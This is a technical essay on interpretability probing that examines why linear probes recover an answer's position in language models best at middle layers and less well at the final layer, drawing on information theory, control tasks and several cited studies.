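Even when the peak layer is chosen without bias, it isn't always meaningful. *Refit the Probe* (2026) points out that when many layers have accuracy close to 100%, the top layer depends on how ties are broken and changes with the seed. On key-value retrieval, Llama-3.1-8B peaks at layer 10 of 32 and Qwen2.5-32B at layer 45 of 64, both with 100.0% accuracy. These peaks are weak evidence of where either model represents the location most clearly.

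The document task gives a clearer answer because no model's accuracy comes near 100%. Llama-3.1-8B peaks at layer 15 and Qwen2.5-32B at layer 55, which is 86% of the way up, so "before the end" describes the peaks better than "early". Both peaks are close to where Enouen and Galhotra found the switch from pointer to answer, after layer 16 in Llama and layer 51 in Qwen. This supports the idea that location probes read the pointer.

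When probes predict something other than location, the final layers sometimes do best. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), the probe predicted whether a prompt came from a test or from real use. Its accuracy peaked 96% and 97% of the way through the layers in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, respectively. In *Reading Between the Layers* (2026), Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues probed mostly small text models on tasks such as classifying sentences. The final layer was best in about 23.5% of 383 comparisons on encoder models, which read text in both directions. On average, the best layer scored 3.0 points higher than the final layer, a much smaller gap than most of the drops for location.

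### When a small drop hides a larger change

A drop of 0.2 points from 100% can't be compared directly with a drop of 27 points, because accuracy depends only on whether the correct position had the highest score. Suppose the correct position's lead over its closest rival is normally distributed, with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. The probe is then almost never wrong. If the average lead halves to 5 and the spread stays the same, accuracy falls only to 99.4%. If the average lead is just 2 at the peak, the probe is right 84% of the time, and halving the lead lowers accuracy to 69%. The location signal weakens by the same proportion in both cases, but accuracy falls by 0.6 points in the first and 15 in the second.

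Llama-3.1-8B loses 0.2 points on key-value retrieval, or about nine prompts in a test set of 4,400. The location stays easy to read in a list of 35 pairs, but the signal may have weakened. On documents, where the same model starts well below 100%, accuracy falls by 23.9 points. A longer list might reveal a larger drop on key-value retrieval as well.

Gated-DeltaNet-1.3B's accuracy drops 1.3 points on that task for a different reason, since it never exceeds 45.5%. Recurrent models are most accurate on items near the end of the list, so most of its correct predictions may be for those easy positions, which the probe can still decode in the final layer.

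### Task, size, training and architecture

All 12 models with attention lost more points on documents than on key-value retrieval. Falcon-H1-1.5B lost 0.4 points on key-value retrieval and 16.6 on documents, while Nemotron-H-8B lost 5.0 and 25.9. Each model's size, training and architecture are the same in both tasks, so the task clearly affects the drop, but it is less clear which feature of the task is responsible. A matching key identifies the gold pair exactly, whereas the gold document has to be distinguished from others on the same subject. The document probes are also trained on far fewer distinct examples, which could make them less accurate at every layer.

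In both transformer families that Hoang and colleagues tested at two sizes, the larger model had a smaller drop. From Pythia-1.4B to Pythia-2.8B, the drop shrank from 16.5 to 13.8 points on key-value retrieval and from 23.5 to 18.8 points on documents. GPT-Neo's key-value drop also shrank, but only because the larger model had a lower peak. The larger model's final accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 62.1% for the smaller one. In the recurrent Mamba family, the key-value drop was 14.1 points in the smaller model and 23.6 in the larger one.

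*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) compares seven sizes of Qwen2.5, using a probe for truth rather than location. The gain from reading the best layer instead of the last mostly shrank as the models got larger. It lowered the probe's error by 0.084 in the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, but by only 0.018 in the largest, with 72 billion. Qwen2.5-32B's small drop on documents fits this pattern, but one model isn't enough to tell whether size is the cause.

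Small models can also have small drops. Falcon-H1-1.5B is about the same size as GPT-Neo-1.3B, but its key-value drop is 0.4 points instead of 27.6. The two differ in architecture, but Falcon-H1 is also much newer, and newer models generally train on more text, which may partly explain the smaller drop. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) found that the best layer's advantage over the last shrank with more pretraining in the vision models it studied, while model size had no significant effect. That comparison is observational and may not carry over to language models. Qwen2.5-32B is a base model and also has a small drop, so fine-tuning on conversations isn't necessary for one.

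Input length also complicates comparisons between models. A list of 35 pairs of random 36-character strings takes up much of the 2,048-token limit of GPT-Neo and Pythia, but Llama-3.1-8B accepts inputs many times longer. In the 2025 version of the study, GPT-Neo-2.7B's drop in accuracy grew as the input got longer.

In the revised version, the most closely matched models for comparing architectures are Mamba2-2.7B and Mamba2Attn-2.7B, which are the same size and were trained on the same text. Mamba2Attn has attention in 6 of its 64 layers. Its final-layer accuracy on key-value retrieval is 90.8%, compared with 55.1% for Mamba2. Its accuracy peaks at layer 37, one of the six attention layers. Attention helps less on documents, where Mamba2Attn peaks 14 points higher than Mamba2 but also falls further, ending at 39.4% compared with 30.0%.

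Across all 21 models, architecture, size, training data and input limit vary together, and Hoang and colleagues say isolating the effect of architecture would take matched pretraining. Qiao, Xu and colleagues did this on a small scale in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), training seven 18-layer models of about 217 million parameters on the same data with the same settings. One uses full attention in every layer. In the other six, every second layer uses a substitute that needs less computation, either attention limited to a window of nearby tokens or one of three kinds of running state.

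Qiao and colleagues hid an eight-digit number in a text of 16,000 tokens and trained a probe to predict which of eight candidates it was, so chance accuracy was 12.5%.

| Substitute in every second layer | Peak (layer of 18) | Final | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full attention) | 95.3 (11) | 74.9 | 20.4 |
| 128-token window | 85.0 (14) | 67.7 | 17.3 |
| 512-token window | 87.3 (12) | 60.0 | 27.3 |
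| 2,048-token window | 72.8 (12) | 45.5 | 27.3 |
| Lightning Attention | 89.1 (12) | 63.4 | 25.7 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.5 (14) | 55.6 | 21.9 |
| Mamba-2 | 78.2 (14) | 35.8 | 42.4 |

All seven models show a large drop, so it doesn't require a particular architecture. Architecture may still affect its size, since the drop with Mamba-2 is twice that with full attention. However, Qiao and colleagues probed only one trained model of each kind, so differences of a few points could be due to chance in training. Hybrids also do worse here than in Hoang and colleagues' averages. Only the hybrid with the 128-token window has a smaller drop than the full-attention model.

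This probe predicts content, but its label behaves much like a location label. The eight candidates, 31415920 to 31415927, differ only in the last digit. Unless the tokeniser treats the whole number as one token, the model's answer starts the same way in every case, and the digit that the probe predicts isn't needed until later. Yu and colleagues, who reported no late fall, instead probed for the digit the model was about to write.

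Qiao and colleagues' figures for individual layers show that the fall can be gradual. In the full-attention model, accuracy after the peak falls from 95.3% to 92.8%, 92.3%, 89.6%, 86.8%, 82.1%, 78.8% and finally 74.9%. The last layer accounts for only 3.9 of the 20.4 points lost, so the final normalisation cannot be the main cause in this model. In Mamba-2, accuracy falls 16 points at the last layer alone.

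## Is the information gone from the final layer, or only harder to read?

In the revised version of their study, Hoang and colleagues could read the gold pair's position from GPT-Neo-1.3B on 89.7% of prompts at the peak layer, but on only 62.1% at the final layer. A fall like this could have three causes. Training may have failed to find the best linear probe for the final layer, which better training would fix. The final state may hold the position in a form that no weighted sum can extract, in which case a more flexible probe would read it. Or the final state may not contain the position at all, in which case no probe could recover it.

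### Mutual information

Information theory gives "missing" an exact meaning. The entropy of a label Y, written H(Y), is the average number of bits it takes to communicate the label. For eleven equally frequent positions, it is log₂ 11 = 3.46 bits. The conditional entropy H(Y|h) is the number of bits that someone would still need after seeing the hidden state h, given unlimited ability to interpret it. The mutual information is the difference between the two:

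I(Y; h) = H(Y) − H(Y|h).

It is 3.46 bits if the state determines the position and 0 if the state is unrelated to it.

Alain and Bengio applied the data-processing inequality to image classifiers. In this notation, it is I(Y; t) ≤ I(Y; h) for any t that depends only on h. So the states of all tokens together cannot gain information about the position as depth increases. They start with all 3.46 bits, because anyone who reads the full prompt can find the gold item.

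The inequality does not constrain the last prompt token in the same way, because that token's next state also depends on the states of other tokens. The last token starts with 0 bits of information about the position, and attention can raise this to as much as 3.46 bits. If a layer removes the position from the last token, attention in a later layer can copy it back from tokens that still encode it.

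After the final layer's attention step, the last token's vector can't gain any information about the position, because only the MLP and the final normalisation remain and both work on that vector alone. These two steps can destroy information about the position or make it harder to read, but the inequality doesn't determine whether they do either.

### Do different prompts always give different states?

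*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that a transformer language model is almost surely injective, meaning that any two different prompts produce different final-layer states at the last token. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, and model components that are real-analytic (a power series describes each one around every point). It also assumes that the starting weights come from a continuous probability distribution and that training takes a finite number of gradient steps of moderate size.

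The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one set of weights that gives the two prompts different final states, for example by making an attention head focus on the first token where they differ. A random draw of weights therefore has zero probability of making the two states equal. The number of possible pairs is finite, so the probability that any pair has equal states is also zero. Finally, they show that gradient steps can't map a region with volume to a set without volume, so this probability is still zero after training.

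They also searched six existing models for collisions and found none among the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, which form about 5 billion pairs. They counted two states as a collision only if the distance between them was below 0.000001. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end. They then appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest states, and found no collisions among the more than 343 billion pairs this gave per model.

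If the theorem applies, the final state determines the prompt, which determines the position of the gold item. H(Y|h) is then zero, so the final state carries all 3.46 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". On this view, probe accuracy falls between its peak and the final layer only because the information becomes harder for the probe to read.

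But the same reasoning applies to layers where the probe is at chance. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extended the theorem to the last token's state after each layer. Mutual information would then be 3.46 bits after layer 1, at the peak and at the end, so it can't explain why probe accuracy rises and falls. The theorem also covers models with random weights, which can't retrieve anything. An injective state is unique to its prompt, like a serial number, but working out the gold item's position from it might require a catalogue of every possible prompt.

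The recovery method in the same study shows that information can be present in hidden states without being easy to read. Nikolaou and colleagues rebuilt 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small without error. Their algorithm used the states of all tokens at one layer and worked from left to right, trying candidates for the next token until the resulting state matched the stored one. Recovering a prompt from the last token's state alone is possible in principle, but they left an efficient method to future work.

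The theorem is also limited to transformers, so as stated it does not cover the nine recurrent models and six hybrids that Hoang and colleagues tested. It holds only for states that real prompts produce. As *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out, parts of a transformer such as normalisation map many different vectors to the same output, so the model cannot be inverted for arbitrary input vectors.

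### Rounding

The theorem treats weights and states as exact real numbers, but *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, by Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, stresses that a transformer works with a finite number of bits. In Llama-3.1-8B, a hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, and specifying one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits. One state therefore can't distinguish all possible prompts of more than about 3,900 tokens, so some different prompts must produce the same state.

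The position of the gold item takes only 3.46 bits, so the final layer has enough capacity to hold it, but rounding could still erase the differences that encode it. Von Strauss shows that if the smallest distance between any two states is m, they all stay distinct as long as each moves by less than m/2. If states move by m/2 or more, two of them can merge.

Von Strauss ran Llama-3 and Qwen models at ordinary 16-bit precision on texts drawn from a pool of 100,000 and found no two texts that produced the same state at any layer. Rounding the stored states to 8 bits per number also produced no collisions, but rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. Raw distances between states grew with depth because the vectors got longer, but the distance between the closest prompts stayed roughly stable relative to vector length.

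This is evidence against a general collapse in the final layers. It is weaker evidence about position, because the prompts were film reviews and web pages, most of which differ in nearly every word. For a location probe, the relevant pairs have the same content and differ only in the gold item's slot. The final states of longer prompts also came closer to merging. As von Strauss lengthened the prompts from 16 to 512 tokens, the final state moved less per changed token in the hardest 1% of pairs.

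### Usable information

Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited ability. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace this reader with a limited one. They first choose a family V of allowed predictors, which here would be all linear probes. H_V(Y|h) is the lowest average cross-entropy loss that any predictor in the family can reach from the state, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without the state. The usable information is

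I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|h).

V-information equals the mutual information if V contains every possible predictor, and it measures exactly how linearly accessible the information is if V contains only linear probes.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with intercepted messages. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with the enemy's plans as the plain text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But it has almost no usable information for a reader without that power. Decryption creates usable information, even though the data-processing inequality rules out any gain in mutual information. A network's layers can also add or remove usable information, so probe accuracy could rise and then fall across layers while the mutual information stays the same.

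A probe's loss on new prompts gives a lower bound on both quantities. A trained probe is one member of the family, so its expected loss can't be below the family's best. For eleven equally frequent positions,

log₂ 11 − test loss ≤ I_V(h → Y) ≤ I(Y; h),

with the loss in bits. If a probe has a test loss of 0.90 in natural-log units, that is 0.90 / 0.693 = 1.30 bits, and the state contains at least 2.16 bits of linearly usable information. The loss on a finite test set only estimates the expected loss, but Xu and colleagues prove that for simple families such as linear predictors, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples.

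Accuracy also yields a bound, through Fano's inequality. If the probe errs on a share e of prompts, the mutual information is at least

log₂ 11 − b(e) − e · log₂ 10,

where b(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. For GPT-Neo-1.3B, the peak accuracy of 89.7% guarantees at least 2.64 bits, and the final accuracy of 62.1% guarantees at least 1.24. Neither figure is an upper limit. The final state could hold all 3.46 bits, and the lower score would only mean that this probe establishes less.

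### An overlap and an exclusive-or

Accuracy can fall in different ways, as two small examples show. In the first, there are only two slots and the state is a single number. The number is normally distributed around −1 if the gold item is in the first slot and around +1 if it is in the second, so the best rule is to guess the second slot whenever the number is positive. This rule is right 84.1% of the time when the standard deviation is 1, but only 69.1% of the time when the standard deviation is 2 with the same averages.

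The two bell curves now overlap more, and mutual information falls from about 0.49 bits to about 0.16. No other rule, linear or nonlinear, could get higher accuracy from this number.

Nothing in a frozen model is random, so the apparent noise in a location probe's input comes from the rest of the prompt, such as the other pairs in the list. The state may also hold that effect somewhere else. Suppose the state consists of two numbers, (y + n, n), where y is −1 or +1 depending on the slot and n is the noise, with standard deviation 2. A linear probe gets 69.1% accuracy from the first number alone and 50% from the second alone. With weights of 1 and −1, it subtracts the second from the first, which gives exactly y and 100% accuracy. A wider spread therefore lowers a good linear probe's accuracy only if the probe can't subtract the cause of the spread. In that case, the positions overlap in every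 direction that the probe can find, even though the state may still determine the position in theory.

In the second example, the state is a pair of numbers, each 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common. The gold item is in the first slot if the numbers are equal and in the second if they differ, which is the exclusive-or arrangement. The state completely determines the slot, so the mutual information between them is the full 1 bit.

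A linear probe extracts none of this information. The average state is (0.5, 0.5) for both slots, so cross-entropy loss is lowest when the probe assigns 50% to each slot for every state. A line can put three of the four points on the correct side, but a probe that uses such a line has a higher average loss. Adding the product ab of the two numbers a and b as a third coordinate makes the slots linearly separable, because a + b − 2ab is 0 when the numbers are equal and 1 when they differ. A small nonlinear probe can learn to compute such a product.

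*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, in which a strongly nonlinear encoding has high total information but low usable information. A nonlinear probe at the final layer can therefore distinguish the two examples, because it does no better than a linear probe when the classes overlap but recovers all the information when it is encoded as an exclusive-or.

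### How a poor fit can produce a drop

Suppose a layer only multiplied every state h by an invertible matrix A. If W was the best set of probe weights before the layer, W·A⁻¹ gives the same scores after it, since W·A⁻¹(A·h) = W·h. An ideal linear probe would therefore be just as accurate after the layer as before. A trained probe can still be much less accurate, because its training starts from small weights and runs for a limited number of steps.

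The simplest way for this to happen is a change in the scale of the features. If A shrinks the informative direction by a factor of 100, the probe needs weights 100 times as large. In ordinary gradient descent, the gradient for those weights also becomes 100 times smaller, so the scores at first change 10,000 times more slowly. A probe that previously converged in a hundred steps could now be far from its best after the same number.

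Hoang and colleagues trained their probes with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the gradient so that one step usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate. In the first version of the paper, from October 2025, the learning rate was 0.05 and each of the 150 training epochs used the whole training set as one batch. Training therefore took 150 steps, which could change a weight by about 7.5 in total. The revised version used a learning rate of 0.005, at which 150 such steps would change a weight by only about 0.75. Small weights are enough to read a position signal that is spread across many coordinates, but a faint signal in a few coordinates needs larger weights, which training might not reach.

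A learning rate can also be too high. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) reports activations of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with a maximum of 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. When a coordinate has a value of 8,000, changing its weight by 0.05 shifts a score by 400, and training may jump back and forth without settling. Such outliers would hurt probes on the middle layers and make the peak-to-final drop look smaller than it is.

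In the revised version of Hoang and colleagues' paper, the final normalisation also changes the scale at the last point of the curve. Researchers usually correct for scale differences by standardising the features, which means subtracting each coordinate's average over the training prompts and dividing by its standard deviation. One learning rate then suits all layers much better.

The effect of regularisation also depends on scale. Weight decay, which Hoang and colleagues set to 0.001 in the revision, pulls the weights towards zero, much like a penalty on their squares. If the informative differences are ten times smaller at one layer than at another, the probe needs weights ten times larger, and the squared penalty is a hundred times larger. Using the same weight decay at every layer therefore favours layers where these differences are large in absolute terms. Choosing it separately for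 each layer, using validation prompts, would remove most of that advantage.

The number of training examples matters most when the signal is faint. A linear boundary in 4,096 dimensions can split up to 4,097 points in general position in any way, so a probe can fit a small training set perfectly using accidental features that don't carry over to new prompts. The revised study trained its key-value probes on about 1,400 different tables but its document probes on only about 236 different questions. Each question appears many times with the gold document in different slots, which helps, but the document probes' training data may still lack variety. Stopping at the lowest validation loss, as Hoang and colleagues did, limits overfitting but doesn't make the training data more varied.

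The two versions of the study suggest that a poor fit isn't the main cause of the drop. At inputs of about 2,000 tokens, the average drop over both tasks was 25.3 points in the first version and 27.8 in the revised version for GPT-Neo-2.7B, 15.4 and 16.3 for Pythia-2.8B, 20.6 and 19.7 for Mamba2-2.7B, and 14.0 and 18.6 for Mamba-2.8B. The learning rate changed tenfold between versions, but the prompts and data splits changed too, so this isn't a clean test of the learning rate. Still, if the drop were an artefact of one particular learning rate, a tenfold change would probably have affected it more.

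### Shuffled labels, control tasks and description length

Shuffling the labels is the most common control. When Hoang and colleagues did this, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the high accuracy at the peak layer is not a by-product of the probing procedure. But a probe that can't learn anything also scores at chance on shuffled labels, so the control can't detect a poor fit and doesn't explain why accuracy drops after the peak.

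Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed a control task that a probe can learn only by memorising. Their real task was to predict a word's part of speech from the states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word one random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

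A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its high control accuracy means it could have reached its real-task score largely by memorising words. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units left the real-task accuracy at 97.2% and lowered the control accuracy to 80.6%. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

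The control also changed which layer ranked higher. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise. Accuracy can therefore drop between two layers because the labels become harder to memorise.

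This explanation is less likely for the location probes. Memorising helps only if the same items recur in the test set, and Hoang and colleagues assigned each table and each question entirely to either the training set or the test set. A random key from a training table won't appear in a test table, so memorising the position of every training key wouldn't improve a probe's test accuracy.

Control tasks also have a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task with random tags, and argues that this doesn't show that the probe is at fault. A state that identifies the word also identifies its random tag, so the representation itself helps the probe do the control task. The injectivity theorem strengthens this objection, because if the state determines the entire prompt, it also determines any label that depends on the prompt, however arbitrary.

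A control also has to preserve any shortcut that a probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when transplanted. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising how early a state is. The control shuffles labels only among states from the same position, so position remains just as useful for predicting them. The real probes still scored higher than the control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 in Qwen2.5-7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. A content probe for retrieval would need a similar control that shuffles answers only among prompts that share a gold slot.

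Description length measures how much effort a probe needs to reach a good score. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine a sender who has the hidden states and the labels, and a receiver who has only the states. With eleven possible positions, the sender transmits a first block of labels at 3.46 bits each. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the next one, where a label with predicted probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A label predicted at 0.5 takes 1 bit, and one predicted at 0.9 takes 0.15 bits. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat until none are left. The total is short only if the probe learns the rule from few examples.

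On part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, probes on the two upper layers had nearly the same accuracy, 97.5% and 97.3%. Their description lengths were 96,000 and 115,000 bits, so the labels took 20% more bits to encode from the top layer. Voita and Titov also found that description length, unlike accuracy, was stable across ten probe settings. Description length would suit Llama-3.1-8B on key-value retrieval, where accuracy stays so close to 100% that it can hardly show whether the position has become harder to learn.

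### What nonlinear probes have found

Lu et al. and Hoang et al. used linear probes to predict the position, so the evidence on nonlinear probes comes from studies that predicted other labels. Li and Subramani used both kinds of probe on 25 models to predict a word's base form (such as "walk" for "walked") and its grammatical form. Their linear probe was a ridge regression, which can be solved exactly, without a learning rate that could be set badly. Its accuracy on the base form still fell with depth, from between 80% and 100% in the early layers of the models tested on English. In Turkish, it fell from 95% to 25%. Accuracy can therefore fall towards the final layer without a failure of gradient descent.

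The nonlinear probe, which had one hidden layer of 64 units, was only slightly more accurate at most depths, and its selectivity was lower. If the base form had moved into something like an exclusive-or arrangement, this probe should have recovered much of the lost accuracy. The probe may have been too small, though, because there are far more base forms than grammatical categories, and 64 units may not be enough to distinguish them all. Distinguishing only eleven positions would be much easier for a probe of the same size.

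*Refit the Probe* found a similar pattern in small models trained on formal tasks such as matching brackets. A probe with one hidden layer did slightly better than a linear one (0.852 against 0.804 in a Mamba model) when the training signal covered the content the probe had to read. It did no better (0.525 against 0.560 in one layer of a transformer) when the signal covered only size.

These results, together with the geometry that Lu and colleagues saw, make the overlap a better model of the drop than the exclusive-or. In Llama-3-8B, the average distance between neighbouring slots shrank after about layer 21. If the position signal shrinks while the rest of the state keeps its size or grows, the slots overlap more and accuracy falls, even if no two states are identical. This is still an inference from results on other labels and from a two-dimensional projection.

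### Checks that would tell the explanations apart

The table lists the results expected under each explanation for four checks on the final layer. "Missing" here means that the position affects the state too little for any practical probe to find it. The definition doesn't require complete absence because the injectivity theorem rules that out in an ideal transformer.

| Check | Poor fit | Nonlinear form | Missing |
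|---|---|---|---|
| Standardise the features, train the linear probe until it converges and tune regularisation per layer | Accuracy rises towards the peak | Stays low | Stays low |
| Train the linear probe on many more tables or questions | Accuracy keeps rising if data was the limit | Levels off below the peak | Levels off below the peak |
| Train a small nonlinear probe on the same splits | Little gain over a well-fitted linear probe | Accuracy rises towards the peak | Stays low |
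| Move the gold item and keep the rest of the prompt fixed | The state moves clearly | The state moves clearly | The state barely moves |

The linear probe has to be trained well before it is compared with a nonlinear one. Otherwise, the nonlinear probe may do better because of its training rather than its extra flexibility. Both probes should be tested on the same new tables and questions, and the loss should be reported along with accuracy, because it gives a bound, in bits, on how much information the layer holds about the answer.

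A nonlinear probe that succeeds shows that the final layer still contains the position, but one that fails may be too small or have too little training data. Richer training targets would make a failure more informative. A researcher could train a small network to reconstruct the peak layer's state from the final layer's state, then apply the peak layer's probe to the reconstruction. Each prompt would then supply thousands of target values instead of one position label.

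The fourth check needs no probe. A researcher would keep the same key and list of pairs but move the gold pair from slot to slot. The correct answer stays the same, so any change in the final state comes from the new order. For comparison, the researcher would also reshuffle the other pairs while keeping the gold pair in place. If moving the gold pair changes the state much more than reshuffling does at the peak layer, but no more than reshuffling does at the final layer, the position signal has weakened to the level of background variation. If moving it still changes the final state much more, that state still carries the position, and a low score means that the probe failed to decode it.

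## Does training to predict the next token explain the fall?

The 21 models that Hoang and colleagues tested in the revised version of their study differ in architecture, size and training data, but all learned to predict the next token. This shared training could explain why probe accuracy falls, because the final layers may lose whatever doesn't help to choose that token as they prepare it. It can't explain why the size of the fall varies as much as it does.

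### What the final state is for

After a middle layer, the last prompt token's hidden state feeds into the next layer at the same position, and the answer tokens generated later can attend to it. The final-layer state is used in neither way, because no layer follows, and it only passes through the final normalisation into the output head. The same holds for recurrent models, where each layer's running state takes its input from the layer below.

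This limits what training can teach the model to store there. During training, every token of a text has its own loss. A middle-layer state influences the prediction at its own position and at all later ones, so storing information there for later tokens can lower the loss. The final-layer state influences only one prediction. If x is the normalised final state and w_v is the output head's row for token v, the token's score is w_v · x, and the gradient of the loss with respect to x is

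Σ_v (p_v − y_v) w_v,

where p_v is the probability that the model gives to token v, and y_v is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The gold item's location doesn't appear in this formula. Training strengthens or weakens a location signal in the final state only as a side effect of changing token scores.

The location of the answer helps the model retrieve it. If the question is who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics and document 2 names Röntgen, information that the answer is in document 2 helps attention find the name. Once the hidden state contains the first token of the name, the output head can predict that token without the location.

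A location signal left over at the final layer can increase the loss. Llama-3's output head has about 128,000 rows in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so nearly every direction changes some tokens' scores relative to others. Suppose the correct token has a score of 10 and the only other likely token has a score of 8. The correct token's probability is then 88.1%, and the loss is 0.127. If the location signal raises the other token's score by 1, the probability falls to 73.1% and the loss rises to 0.313. Training should therefore favour weights that keep the location signal from raising the scores of likely but incorrect tokens.

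If training to predict the next token explains the fall, a label that helps choose the next token should stay readable up to the final layer, while a label that only helps find the answer should become less readable after the last layer that uses it.

### Outweighing, overwriting and cancelling

Although a layer can only add to the residual stream, later layers can make the location harder to read by outweighing, overwriting or cancelling it.

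Outweighing means that later layers add much larger contributions in other directions, so the difference between slots stays the same size but becomes a small share of the vector. A well-fitted linear probe loses little accuracy when this happens. If outweighing causes the fall, standardising the features and training the probe for longer should undo it.

Overwriting means adding new content in the directions that already encode the location. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for the first slot and −1 for the second, and a later layer adds +3 or −3 depending on the answer's first token. The coordinate is now 4 or −2 for the first slot and 2 or −4 for the second, so a threshold at zero picks the right slot only half the time. Among prompts with the same answer token, the slots still differ by 2. If overwriting causes the fall, a probe should be able to recover the location among prompts that share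 an answer, or when it can read the answer token elsewhere in the state and subtract its effect.

A layer can cancel the location signal by adding its negative. Suppose the coordinate is 1 for one slot and −1 for the other. If the layer adds −0.8 to the first and +0.8 to the second, they end up at 0.2 and −0.2. Ordinary variation between prompts can then hide the difference, even if all the prompts have the same answer. With a standard deviation of 0.5, probe accuracy falls from 97.7% to 65.5%. If cancelling causes the fall, switching off the attention heads or MLPs that do the subtracting should restore accuracy.

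Lu and colleagues found that the distances between neighbouring slots shrink in the later layers of Llama-3-8B, which suggests cancelling. All 11 of their prompts contained the same documents and had the same answer. New content about the answer, or large contributions that don't depend on the slot, would therefore shift all 11 states by about the same amount and leave the distances unchanged. To bring the states closer together, later layers must add something that differs from slot to slot and opposes the existing differences.

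This inference depends on a projection onto two directions, and information about the location may have moved into directions that the projection leaves out. Lu and colleagues also used UMAP, a projection designed to keep neighbouring points together rather than to preserve distances. They found a similar pattern, with more order in the middle layers than in the earliest and final ones.

Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher could test for cancelling directly. For two slots, let d(l) be the difference between their average states after layer l, measured along the directions that the peak layer's probe uses. Then

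d(L) = d(p) + c(p+1) + … + c(L),

where p is the peak layer, L is the final layer before normalisation, and c(l) is the difference in what layer l adds for the two slots. Terms with the opposite sign to d(p) would reveal cancelling, and splitting each term by head and MLP would show which components are responsible. The researcher could then switch those components off and retrain the final layer's probe. Without such measurements, the evidence that late layers erase the location remains indirect.

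### Refusals, correct answers and cutoff dates

Comparing several labels within one model tests the prediction better than comparing labels across models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) did this with the 28-layer Qwen3-1.7B. Kazei asked the model 784 factual questions, 488 of them about events after its knowledge cutoff. The model answered 235 correctly and 402 incorrectly, and refused to answer the other 147.

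The probes used the last prompt token's state at each layer. Kazei standardised the features and kept only their 16 main directions, so a simple change of scale between layers can't explain the differences between the curves. In the table, the baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the more common class. The last column lists the layers whose accuracy is within one standard deviation of the peak.

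| Label | Baseline | Peak accuracy | Peak layer | Layers close to the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or wrong answer | 73.2 | 89.4 | 28 | 16–28 |
| Correct answer or not | 70.0 | 82.4 | 18 | 10–28 |
| Question from before or after the cutoff | 62.2 | 98.2 | 13 | 10–20 |

Almost all of the refusals begin with "As of my knowledge cutoff", so the refusal label nearly coincides with whether the next token is "As". When Kazei passed the refusal probe's direction through the output head, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as". The correctness probe's direction showed no comparable pattern.

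Intervening on the last layer's output confirmed the link to the opening word. Kazei took 30 questions the model had answered wrongly and pushed the last prompt token's state towards refusal by about 0.9 times its own length. The model then began 97% of its answers with a typical refusal opening, but only 30% of them turned into actual refusals. The direction therefore controls the first word much more than the rest of the answer.

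The cutoff label fits the other half of the prediction. All 147 refusals were to questions about events after the cutoff, so the model probably uses the date to decide whether to refuse. The date is most readable at layer 13 and the refusal at the end, but probe accuracy for the date falls little after its peak, and Kazei describes its curve as staying high.

The correctness probe is weaker evidence, although its peak in the middle of the network seems to fit the explanation. Its accuracy at the final layer is within one standard deviation of the peak, so the peak's position may be noise. The probe also beat the best question-only classifier by only 2.4 points, so it may mostly detect how hard a question looks. Whether an answer is correct depends on facts outside the model, so the model may not need this label at any layer.

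Other models give mixed results. Probe accuracy for the refusal label peaks at the final layer in Llama 3.2 3B but at layer 19 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, even though Gemma's refusal direction also corresponds to the usual opening words of its refusals. So accuracy can peak well before the final layer even for a label closely tied to the next token, although the peak layer alone doesn't show how much accuracy is lost afterwards.

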